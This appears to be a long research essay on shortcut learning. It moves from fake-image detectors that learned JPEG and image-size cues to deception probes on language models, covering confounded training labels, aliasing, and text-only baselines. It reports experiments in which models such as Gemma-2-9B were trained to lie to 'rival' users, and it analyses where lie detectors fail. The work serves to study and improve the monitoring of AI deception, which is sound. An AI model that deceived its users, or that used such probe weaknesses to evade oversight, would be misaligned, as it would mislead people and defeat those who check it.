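The researchers trained a ResNet50 detector on pictures from one generator at a time. Each version was nearly perfect on its own generator and poor on others. Compressing the generated test pictures, even lightly, made the detectors label many more of them as real. This could have happened because the detectors had learned to recognise JPEG files, or because they had learned a genuine trace of generation that compression destroys.

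To separate these explanations, the researchers took real photographs of faces that nobody had compressed. A real photograph contains no trace of generation, so compression has none to destroy. They saved the photographs as JPEG files at lower and lower quality and gave them to the detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney. All of the photographs are real, so the accuracy is simply the share that the detector labelled as real:

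| Uncompressed | Quality 95 | Quality 90 | Quality 80 | Quality 70 | Quality 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.45% | 94.84% | 98.93% | 99.95% | 99.99% | 100% |

Throwing away information made the detector more accurate, though it normally makes a classifier worse. The improvement makes sense if the detector treated compression as a sign that a picture was real.

To measure how much the compression bias mattered, Grommelt and colleagues removed it and retrained the detectors. They used only photographs saved at quality 96 and compressed the generated pictures to the same quality. The new detectors were more robust, averaging 67% accuracy on test data compressed at quality 95, compared with 54% for the old ones. But without that compression, they were only marginally better at recognising pictures from other generators.

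The larger gain came when the researchers also matched the size of the pictures. Each generator produces pictures of a fixed size, between 128 and 1,024 pixels on a side, while ImageNet photographs vary. A detector resizes every picture to the same size before classifying it, which leaves traces that depend on the amount of resizing. For example, the detector trained on BigGAN, whose pictures measure 128 by 128, made most of its mistakes on very small real photographs.

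With compression and size both matched, average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a different type of detector. Accuracy rose even though matching had cut the training set from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000. It fell in one case, by about seven points, when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion pictures were tested on pictures from Wukong, a generator with the same output size. The shared size had presumably inflated the earlier figure.

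### Why it is hard to remove a format shortcut

A shortcut can remain even when both classes use the same file type. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a set of 2,000 faces, half real and half generated, all of them JPEG files of the same size. Every JPEG file contains a table that sets how coarsely to round each frequency. All the real faces have one table and all the generated faces have another, so a program could sort them perfectly using only the tables.

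Trying to remove a shortcut can also create a new one. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for fake photographs in online product reviews. The real photographs were WebP files, because the hosting service had converted them, and the generated pictures were JPEG files. The paper reports performance as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.09 for guessing, because about 9% of the test pictures were fake.

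Their best detector scored 0.9999 on products that were not in its training data. When they converted the fake test pictures to WebP, its score fell to 0.7254. The scores of five public detectors trained on other data changed by at most 0.07, so the conversion had not simply removed the evidence that the pictures were fake.

The researchers then converted all the fake pictures, but not the real ones, to WebP and trained a new detector. It scored 0.9976 on test pictures that had gone through the same conversion. But it caught only a quarter of the fake pictures in their original format, and its median estimate of the probability that one was fake was 0.0004. The detector had learned to recognise the output of the researchers' converter.

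Putting both classes through the same final conversion worked. In a comparison that isolated this change, it raised the score on original files by 0.176. The best version scored 0.892. The final conversion still did not erase all traces of earlier processing. When the researchers saved the same pictures in eight different ways, a third of the pictures crossed the detector's threshold in at least one of them.

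Much the same could happen with a deception probe. Suppose a researcher uses a language model to shorten the deceptive replies in a dataset because they are longer than the honest ones. If the researcher doesn't edit the honest replies with the same model, the probe can learn to recognise the model's editing style.

### Traces that generators leave behind

Some invisible high-frequency patterns come from the image generator rather than from a flaw in the dataset. Many generators enlarge a small picture, a step called upsampling, and this can leave a regular pattern in the result. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) explains how this happens in generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading type of image generator at the time. One common upsampling method doubles an image's size by inserting zeros between its pixels and then smoothing over the gaps.

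A row of four equal pixels is enough to show the problem. After the zeros go in, 5, 5, 5, 5 becomes

5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0

The new row is a constant 2.5 plus a stripe that alternates between +2.5 and −2.5. The stripe is the fastest wave possible, and it was absent from the original row, which had no variation. In general, inserting zeros copies the small picture's spectrum into the high frequencies of the large one.

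The generator then has to filter out the copy. If it adds half of each neighbour to every pixel, the row (apart from its ends) becomes 5, 5, 5, 5, and the stripe is gone. But a generator learns its filter from data, and the filter may be slightly off. If it adds only 0.4 of each neighbour, the row becomes 5, 4, 5, 4, and a faint stripe remains. In two dimensions, the leftover pattern looks like a checkerboard. A stronger filter would remove it but could also blur the picture, making it easy to recognise as fake.

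*Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) provides experimental evidence that upsampling causes the pattern. It trained three versions of the generator StyleGAN on photographs of bedrooms, changing only the upsampling method. The more elaborate methods, which smooth over more pixels, left weaker patterns in the spectrum.

The traces vary with a generator's design. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) notes that a known difference between GAN pictures and real ones, in how quickly their spectra fall off at high frequencies, largely disappears if the designer replaces zero insertion in the last upsampling step. The paper studies another trace, a small rise at the very end of the spectrum, which also appears in generators that don't use zero insertion in that step. It links this rise to the nonlinear functions inside trained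 networks.

A detector can get a near-perfect score by relying on either upsampling patterns or JPEG patterns. An upsampling pattern is legitimate evidence that a generator made the picture, because it comes from the process that made it, whereas a JPEG pattern comes from how someone saved the file. A generated picture is still generated after someone saves it as a JPEG, so a detector that changes its answer for that reason is wrong.

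A detector can rely on a real trace of image generation and still fail when images are compressed. In *CO-SPY*, Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used images from 22 generators to test two detectors that depend on upsampling traces. The detectors averaged 85% accuracy, even though many of the generators were new to them, but light JPEG compression lowered their accuracy by about 17%. Detectors based on the content of the picture lost only about 2% under compression, but were only around 50% accurate on the newest generators. So a detector that fails on compressed fakes may have learned either a shortcut or a real trace that compression erases. The test on uncompressed real photographs can distinguish the two.

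### Matching real and fake pictures

Researchers now usually try to prevent shortcuts by making each fake from a real photograph, so that the two have the same content, size and format. One common method passes the photograph through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and then rebuilds it. The copy looks like the original but contains traces of a generator, because many image generators use the rebuilding half as their last step.

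*Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (Chen, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found that even in these pairs, the copies have more high-frequency detail than the photographs. This is probably because JPEG compression had removed such detail from the photographs and the autoencoder put some back. A detector that uses frequency flagged 93% of the copies. Deleting some of the highest frequencies made little visible difference but sharply reduced that rate.

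It is a little unclear whether the extra high-frequency detail is evidence of generation or a bias. The autoencoder did add it, but it stands out only because compression had removed such detail from the photographs. An uncompressed photograph would have plenty. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the amount of high-frequency detail as a bias. They replace the highest frequencies in each copy with those of the original photograph, then blend the two pictures to bring them closer still.

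With the same network and training settings, training on these pairs worked better than training on plain autoencoder copies. On GenImage, with formats matched, the average of the accuracies on real and fake pictures rose from 86.2% to 95.5%. On Synthbuster, another collection of fakes, it rose from 85.2% to 94.6%. If the extra detail had been good evidence of generation, removing it should have made the detector worse.

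The drawback of closely matched pairs is that the detector learns only the traces of whatever made the copies. In *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on autoencoder copies and another on copies from SRGAN, a network that sharpens degraded pictures. The first did better on fakes from diffusion models, which produce pictures by gradually removing noise, and the second did better on fakes from GANs. A single detector trained on both kinds of copies did not consistently combine their strengths.

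Matching also deals only with differences that someone has thought of. In *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors then find other shortcuts. Their evidence that one detector's training loss collapsed within about 100 steps is weak, since a legitimate trace could also be easy to learn. However, adding a little random noise to the detector's internal features slowed the collapse and improved accuracy on new generators, which fits the shortcut explanation better.

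### Fake-image detection in 2026

Detectors still make many errors on images from new generators. In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained five detectors on art from older diffusion models and tested them on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has a newer design. The detectors misclassified many of the new images as human-made, but still rarely labelled human art as AI-generated.

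Some researchers build detectors without training them on real and fake pictures. One method adds faint noise to a picture and measures how much its representation in a general-purpose vision network changes, on the assumption that real photographs change less. Another passes the picture through an autoencoder and measures how much the picture changes, on the assumption that fakes change less. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested both methods on 800 real photographs and 700 fakes from seven generators.

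The noise method's results depended on the amount of noise. With very faint noise, its AUROC was above 0.5 for every generator. At a medium level, it was 0.93 for BigGAN but fell to about 0.41 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which means the method tended to rank that generator's fakes as more real than photographs. The overall AUROC at this level was 0.69, which didn't show this reversal. With strong noise, the AUROC for Stable Diffusion 1.5 dropped to 0.15. The autoencoder method's results depended on whether the researchers resized the pictures first. For BigGAN, one version scored 0.91 with resizing and 0.53 without it.

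The audit also found a milder case of format bias. One version of the autoencoder method seemed to improve when Zhou and Wang compressed the test pictures heavily, with AUROC rising from 0.740 to 0.762. This was partly because the real photographs were already JPEG files and so lost less when compressed again. When Zhou and Wang first saved every picture in the same format, the gain halved, and what remained came almost entirely from BigGAN. But saving everything in the same format changed the scores on otherwise unaltered pictures by no more than 0.01. A flaw in a dataset doesn't necessarily inflate every detector's score. These methods had never trained on the biased data, so they couldn't learn its shortcut.

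### Whether deception leaves a comparable trace

Upsampling leaves a trace because a generator that uses it applies the same operation to every picture. Deception is less uniform because it depends on what a model represents as true, its output and the belief that output is meant to create. There's no obvious reason for a language model to handle all of this with one fixed operation.

The most plausible candidate for a signal that comes from lying itself is a mismatch between what the model represents as true and what it says. To give a wrong date on purpose, a model would usually need some representation of the right date, if only to avoid it, whereas an honest mistake would not involve this mismatch. A probe that detected it would be using a product of lying, much as a fake-image detector can use the upsampling pattern that image generation produces.

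Even so, this would be a trace of knowingly saying something false, which is not quite the same as deception. A model might show this trace when a teacher asks it for a wrong quiz answer, but not when it misleads someone with carefully chosen true facts.

Many training sets use an instruction to "pretend" to be deceptive. This instruction is in some ways like a file format, because the researcher adds it to one class and not the other. If it also produces the state that occurs in real deception, the training data contain traces of both the instruction and that state, and a high score on similar data can't show which the probe has learned.

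### A test that carries over to probes

The test with uncompressed photographs doesn't depend on anything specific to images. It needs a nuisance variable, a property that differs between the classes but shouldn't affect the answer. The researcher changes that property within a single class and checks whether the score changes too.

Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, turn this into a measurement. If C(x) is the detector's score for a picture x, and T(x) is the picture after a change such as compression, the score shift is

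Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x)

They average this over real pictures and over fakes separately. To show how it works, they trained three detectors on the same real and fake pictures with different compression. A score of 1 means "fake", so a negative shift is a move towards "real":

| Training data | Average shift, real pictures | Average shift, fake pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes randomly compressed | +0.08 | −0.03 |
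| Only the real pictures compressed | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only the fake pictures compressed | +0.62 | +0.25 |

Ricker and colleagues expect that if compression only hides the evidence, both averages will move towards 0.5, and so in opposite directions. They call a detector biased if the two shifts don't roughly cancel. By this standard, none of the six published detectors they tested was completely free of bias.

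Accuracy alone doesn't always reveal the problem. On one pair of datasets, compression pushed the scores of a detector called AIDE towards "real" while its accuracy and AUROC went up.

The cancelling rule can also mislead. A detector might respond only to a genuine upsampling trace and classify everything else as real. Compression would erase the trace and move the fakes towards "real", but the real photographs would stay where they were. The shifts wouldn't cancel, even though the detector had learned no shortcut. It is therefore safest to look first at the class that lacks what the detector is supposed to find, which is real photographs for image detectors and honest replies for deception probes.

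Suppose a probe gives honest replies an average score of −1 and deceptive ones +1, and that the deceptive replies in its training data more often contained bullet points. A researcher could add bullet points to the honest replies without changing what they claim. If their average score rises to 0.6, the bullet points alone account for 1.6 points of the 2-point gap between honest and deceptive replies. If it stays near −1, the probe probably isn't using bullet points, though it may be using something else.

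This works only for properties that a researcher can change without changing whether the reply is honest. Ricker and colleagues note that their method can't measure biases in what a picture shows, because the subject is part of the picture. The topic of a reply raises the same difficulty. If all the deceptive examples are about finance and all the honest ones are about medicine, a light edit can't change the topic, so the researcher will need new honest replies about finance and deceptive ones about medicine.

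## Checking what the training labels can and cannot tell apart

The JPEG shortcut was visible in the data before anyone trained a detector, because the real photographs were JPEG files and the fakes were not. A researcher can check a deception probe's training data in the same way, by listing every feature that might coincide with the label and counting how often each one does.

A dataset might contain 200 lies and 200 honest replies. The lies come from collection A, where the system prompt tells the model to deceive, and the honest replies come from collection B, where the system prompt does not.

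| Variable | Lies that have it | Honest replies that have it | Agreement with the label | Conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to deceive | 200 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Comes from collection A | 200 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Statement is false | 196 | 12 | 96% | 16 |
| Model plays a salesperson | 190 | 10 | 95% | 20 |
| Longer than 100 words | 150 | 60 | 72.5% | 110 |
| Contains a bulleted list | 120 | 40 | 70% | 120 |
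| Answer is the letter A | 100 | 100 | 50% | 200 |

A conflicting example is one where the variable and the label disagree, such as an honest reply from a salesperson. Only these examples let the fitting procedure distinguish the two. The instruction has no conflicting examples, so a probe that detects only the instruction would score perfectly on this dataset. The salesperson role has 20, but a probe that relied on the role alone would still be right 95% of the time, and the penalty on large weights might keep it from fitting the other 5%. The safest level of agreement between variable and label is 50%. Agreement of 0% would be as bad as 100%, because a probe can reverse the variable.

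### A game in which the truth and the right answer coincide

Jayabahu built a game that shows what happens when two variables agree completely. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for it, and the model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers in a letter code that changes at random from trial to trial. If L stands for 0 and K for 1, the possibilities are:

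| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | K |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | L |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | L |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | K |

The truth probe predicts the secret bit from the activation just before the model answers. The random code stops it from using the letter, but on ally trials the bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe fitted on those trials to predict the bit therefore has the same training labels as one fitted to predict the prescribed answer, and ends up with the same weights. We cannot tell from these trials which of the two the probe has learned.

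Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In signal processing, aliasing happens when someone samples a fast wave too rarely and gets the same values a slow wave would give. In both cases, two different things agree at every point examined, but the aliasing in this game comes from confounded labels and doesn't involve frequencies.

The two readings make opposite predictions on rival trials, where the prescribed answer is always the reverse of the bit. Suppose an ally-fitted probe assigns scores of 0.2 and 0.9 to two rival trials with bit 1, and 0.5 and 1.4 to two with bit 0. The bit-1 trial scores higher in one of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The AUROC for the prescribed answer uses the same scores with the labels swapped, which reverses the three wrongly ordered pairs and the one correctly ordered pair and gives 0.75. Ties count as half under either labeling, so the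 two AUROCs always add up to one. A truth probe that scores far below 0.5 on these trials is therefore a good detector of the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, with rewards for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, until it lied on every rival trial tested. At the last layer, a truth probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs, so the first probe's low score does not by itself show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

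The ally-fitted probe doesn't always follow the prescribed answer. It scored 0.815 on a version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.969 on a version of Mistral-7B, both of which had learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit. In the models where it failed at the last layer, it often read the truth correctly at earlier layers. The training labels were equally ambiguous in every case, so nobody could have predicted these results from them.

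The mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally-fitted probe about 350, so some of the mixed probe's improvement could come from the extra data. The comparison also needs rival trials with known answers, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

A more serious problem is that the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. To check this, Jayabahu made a version where the model has to work out the bit. For example, a prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading something the model had computed. However, this model lied on only about 55%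 of rival trials, and Jayabahu tried and failed to train a model to lie reliably on this version.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare a model under different prompts, or at different stages of training, by fitting a new probe each time. If more than one feature fits the training labels, each new probe may track a different feature, and the difference will look like a change in the model.

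Jayabahu tested this by giving the same Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals, fitting a probe on one version and then freezing its weights. On the other 14, the frozen probe's AUROC for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while probes refitted on each version's ally trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The gap was largest on one version, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials from that version, so the usual validation would have passed both.

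A refitted probe is sometimes a better choice than a frozen one. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the game with a stated bit to the version where the model must work out the bit, the lowest score was 0.282, but a refitted probe reached 1.000. Reporting both scores is therefore useful. If only the refitted score changes, the change may come from the probe rather than the model.

### How much depends on the choice of instructions

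Deception probes are usually trained on the same factual sentences preceded by an instruction either to be honest or to deceive, and this setup has a similar ambiguity. To measure how much the wording of the instructions matters, Natarajan and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 57 pairs of instructions. Of these, 34 express the general contrast in different ways, such as "Always tell the truth" and "Always tell lies". Another 16 target particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and the other seven are controls for behaviors such as joking and role-play.

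The researchers then trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pair, the factual sentences, the layer and the tokens used. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the sentences and 0.6% for the tokens. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

The standard pair did especially badly on one benchmark, where the model is under pressure to contradict facts it knows. Its AUROC there was 0.374. Reversing the scores would have given 0.626, but a developer without labelled examples would have had no reason to reverse them. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the results were:

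| Instruction pair | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pair | 0.689 | |
| One pair for all ten, chosen on a small validation set | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best pair for each benchmark, chosen from the results | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The larger gain is partly luck, because taking the highest of many scores on the same data favours probes that happened to do well on it. Natarajan and colleagues checked this by choosing the best probe on half of each benchmark and testing it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new test data for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 cases and ranked in the top three in eight, compared with about three cases expected by chance. So matching a probe to a kind of deception seems to help, but probably by less than 0.108.

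### Do instruction pairs capture intent?

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction pairs capture the intent to deceive rather than the content of what the model says. They found that changing the instruction mattered far more than changing the factual sentences, and they reason that the instruction affects the kind of intent while the sentences affect only the content.

They are probably right about content, but this follows from using the same sentences after both instructions. The result is much weaker evidence about intent, because a probe that had learned to detect the word "deceptive", or a villainous persona, would also depend heavily on the instructions and hardly at all on the topic of the sentences.

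To find out whether a probe detects lying or the instruction to lie, one needs examples where the two come apart. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often they agree when the model writes its own answers and sees each instruction equally often:

agreement = ½ · [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest and d_deceptive are how often the model lies under the honest and deceptive instructions, respectively. For Llama-3.1-8B in the ally and rival game, these rates were 0.118 and 0.688. Agreement was (0.882 + 0.688)/2 = 0.785, so about a fifth of the trials are conflicting examples. Gemma-2-9B always obeyed both instructions, so it had none. At 99% agreement, a researcher would need about 2,500 trials to get 25 conflicting ones. The standard recipe doesn't allow this comparison because its training data contain no lies.

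Jayabahu tried such a test in the game, training probes to recognise the deceptive instruction in four wordings and testing them on a fifth. At layers 24 and 32, the AUROC was at least 0.974 for every held-out wording, so these probes had learned more than particular words. But when the model sometimes disobeyed the deceptive instruction, the scores did not reliably separate its lies from its truthful answers. At the last layer, the AUROC for separating them was 0.607 with one wording held out and 0.080 with another. The probes evidently recognised the instruction without consistently tracking whether the model followed it, though only these two wordings had enough disobedient trials to test, and the game is very simple.

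False alarms on honest text also count against the intent reading. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested existing deception probes on sarcasm, on games where the user asks for wrong answers only, and on lines the model recites or translates. The probes often flagged these replies, although none were meant to mislead. Natarajan and colleagues found that their standard probe flagged a lot of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer that a probe for intent to deceive should have passed. The answer came from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, whose instructions allowed it to leave out or play down certain facts to protect the company.

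The Boeing example suggests the probe may respond to a model departing from its instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests this and several other possibilities. In its compliance test, a model might be asked "What is 7+6?" and told to answer in square brackets. The true answer, (13), breaks the instruction, while the false one, [11], follows it. In other tests, the true answer differs from the one to which the model assigns a higher probability, or from what its persona believes.

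They also had models answer factual questions as an ordinary assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther. At first, the system prompt gave the label away, because only the characters said false things. The researchers then inserted both answers after the character's prompt. These are the AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for ranking true answers as more honest than false ones:

| Test | Instruction-pair probe | "Did you lie?" probe | Von Klinski and colleagues' probe |
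|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, each answer after its own prompt | 0.862 | 0.901 | 0.980 |
| Characters, both answers after the same prompt | 0.438 | 0.328 | 0.976 |
| Truth against likelihood | 0.399 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Truth against the persona's belief | 0.747 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Truth against compliance | 0.170 | 0.141 | 1.000 |

A model playing a flat-earther isn't clearly deceiving anyone, so a deception probe that doesn't flag its answers hasn't obviously failed. The compliance test involves no role-play, so that defense doesn't apply there. One possible reason for the 0.170 is that the inserted sentences in the original recipe were true facts, which complied with the honest instruction but violated the deceptive one. The "deceptive" label therefore coincided with not following the instruction. Dropping the last few tokens should hide some of this, but perhaps not all.

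Evidence also suggests that probes trained on instructed responses detect more than the instruction. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios that each stated a fact and then asked about it. In one set, the prompt told the model to answer honestly or to deceive. In the other, the prompt only gave the model a reason to deceive, and another language model judged whether it had. A probe trained on the instructed set scored 0.918 on the uninstructed set, and a probe trained on the uninstructed set scored 0.999 on the instructed set.

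The first result can't depend on detecting an instruction to deceive, since the uninstructed set had none. That probe was also trained on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it hadn't learned the style of deceptive replies. The labels also didn't seem easy to predict from the scenarios, since a probe trained and tested on the last prompt token of the uninstructed set reached only 0.604.

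Still, every prompt stated the true fact, so the probe may have detected a mismatch between the reply and the prompt rather than an intent to mislead. Luikham also reports the combination of tokens that worked best. The result may not generalize to other kinds of deception. A detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) was nearly perfect on instructed deception but close to chance on most unprompted deception, though some of the lies it missed were very similar to the truthful replies.

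The evidence suggests that instruction-pair probes detect several things, including the instruction, compliance with it and probably something that also occurs in uninstructed deception. This evidence is not enough to claim that they capture intent.

### Designing data that separates the candidates

To separate lying from the instruction to lie, a training set needs four kinds of example, ideally in equal numbers:

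| | Model lies | Model tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to deceive | It obeys | It disobeys |
| No such instruction | It lies under pressure or for gain | It answers normally |

The instruction then matches the label only half the time. It is hard to get a model to disobey an instruction to deceive, or to lie without one. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, obeyed Jayabahu's deceptive instructions in all 1,490 rival trials that included them.

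Von Klinski and colleagues filled the gap by writing the answers themselves. In one example, they told the model to answer "No" to every question, asked whether oxygen has the symbol O, and inserted both "Yes" and "No" as replies. They labeled each reply only by whether it was correct, so the reply that obeyed the instruction was labeled false. They trained the probe in the last column of the table above on such examples together with plain true and false statements.

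Its perfect scores on the last three tests aren't surprising, because the training data was designed with those problems in mind. The 0.976 on characters is better evidence, since the training data contained no characters. But this is a truth probe, trained on whether statements are correct, so it has no obvious way to detect a model that misleads someone with true facts. There are probably other confounders too. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on those three tests but scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

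Crossing every variable in this way soon becomes impractical, because each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of groups, so five variables need 32. Surface cues such as format, length or the letter of the answer are easier to vary at random, as Jayabahu did with the letter code. A researcher can then cross only the variables that are hard to randomise, such as the instruction and the persona.

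The model's beliefs need to be measured separately. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked a model each multiple-choice question ten times in a neutral setting and kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then used a hint to push the model towards a different answer, and left out replies that mentioned the "answer key", since these would reveal the label. A weakness of this method is that the hint might change what the model believes instead of making it lie.

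Ordinary data rarely show whether a probe follows the facts or the model's beliefs. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer questions about mathematics and films, then asked each model whether its own answer was right. The model's judgement usually matches the facts, so Lu looked at cases where the model confidently misjudged its answer. In all eight comparisons, directions fitted to correctness in one subject and tested on the other tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. This is a serious flaw in a detector of factual errors, but it might be an advantage in a lie detector, because a lie depends on what the model believes.

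### What no dataset can separate

Even when lies and honest replies have exactly the same words, they must differ in something else. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark where models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Nearly all the lies are denials, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. The paper therefore also compares only the replies that read "I do not know the answer." For Llama-3.3-70B, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, directions built from deceptive and honest role-play did no better than random directions might.

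They had more success with a direction based on knowledge. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and inserted the same denials after all of them. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. But a text classifier could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, and 86% of the time in a second set with more closely matched questions. The direction might therefore reflect the kind of question as well as whether the model knows the answer.

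Better matching can reduce this problem but can't remove it. A model with fixed weights computes the same activations for the same text, so if a probe scores two examples differently at some token, the text up to that token must differ. An experiment on a single model therefore can't keep all the text the same and vary only whether the model is deceiving.

Running two models on the same transcripts can help test whether a probe relies on the text alone. Al Zami and colleagues did this with models fine-tuned (given extra training) to deny knowing a user's gender and the original versions of those models. If a probe separates the lies only in the fine-tuned model's activations, the text alone can't be the reason, though fine-tuning may have changed more than whether the model lies. On the fine-tuned Llama, the knowledge direction scored only a few hundredths above the range of random directions,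 and on the fine-tuned Mistral it scored within that range.

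## Comparing the probe with text-only classifiers and removing cue words

Counting conflicting examples only works for features that someone has thought to list. A researcher can check thousands of words and phrases at once by training a classifier on the text of the same examples rather than the activations, using the same labels. If this text-only classifier does as well as the probe, the wording alone was enough to predict the labels.

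### How a word-count classifier works

Naive Bayes, one of the simplest methods, compares how often each word occurs in the two classes. Suppose "definitely" accounts for 30 of every 10,000 words in the deceptive training replies and 10 in the honest ones. Each "definitely" in a new reply adds log(30/10) = 1.10 to the reply's score. If "perhaps" accounts for 5 of every 10,000 words in the deceptive replies and 20 in the honest ones, each "perhaps" adds log(5/20) = −1.39. A reply that contains "definitely" twice and "perhaps" once gets a total of 0.81 from these words, and because the total is positive, it counts towards "deceptive".

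Many studies instead use TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies each word's count by a weight that is larger for words found in fewer texts. A logistic regression then learns a coefficient for each word. Both methods can also count n-grams (runs of n words).

The text-only classifier should be given all the text that could have influenced the activations, including the instruction. The probe's activations come from the reply, but they contain information from the instruction. In the standard recipe for deception probes, the same half-sentences follow both the honest and the deceptive instructions, so a word-count classifier given only the replies would score exactly 0.5. If it is also given the instructions, it can score perfectly by detecting the word "deceptive".

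### What a match does and does not show

A good text-only score shows that the data allow a shortcut, but not that the probe takes it. The clearest evidence for this distinction comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained a model on SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, using only one of the two sentences. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model that saw both.

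They then picked examples that a one-sentence model or a word counter got right, and rewrote the other sentence so that the correct answer changed. A model that ignored the rewritten sentence would keep its old answer and be wrong. The two-sentence model was right on 76% to 90% of the edited SNLI examples for five of the six kinds of change, and on 42% for the sixth. A word counter that saw both sentences got only 16% right. The two-sentence model had evidently learned much more than the shortcut in its training data.

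Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, ran a similar test on ten datasets and found that models relied on such shortcuts on some datasets but not others. They point out that a classifier trained on part of the input is different from the model being studied, so its score measures the data rather than that model.

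If a word counter has an AUROC of 0.95 and a deception probe has 0.97, the two might use the same cues, or the probe might use a real sign of deception that coincides with them. It helps to look at the examples the word counter gets wrong, because a probe that gets those right must be using something else.

A poor text-only score doesn't show that the probe avoids shortcuts. Word counts miss layout, punctuation and most word order, and a probe could use any of these.

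### Probes and word counts on the same data

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. This is a sensible minimum, but a probe may beat a word-count classifier only because it captures more of the information in the text. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 at telling positive from negative sentiment, while a method based on activations reached 0.97. The paper attributes the gap to phrases like "not bad", whose meaning is available from the text but depends on how the words combine.

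TF-IDF alone scored 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Its toxicity score fell from 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled training examples to 0.836 with 500, so training the TF-IDF classifier on too little data will make the probe look better by comparison.

Results on behaviours closer to deception are mixed:

- *Sycophancy.* *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained TF-IDF classifiers on model replies. They scored 0.91 and 0.97 on the two datasets for Gemma-3-12B, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. For Llama-3.1-8B they scored 0.84 and 0.88, which was 0.03 to 0.08 below.
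- *Deciding to deceive.* *The Point of No Return* (2026) looks for the point in a model's written reasoning where it commits to deceiving. Word counts were close to chance, whether they came from the latest sentence or from all the reasoning so far. Activations carried a useful signal.
- *Deciding whether to speak up.* In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes beat a TF-IDF classifier only modestly before the model reasoned, but by a lot afterwards.

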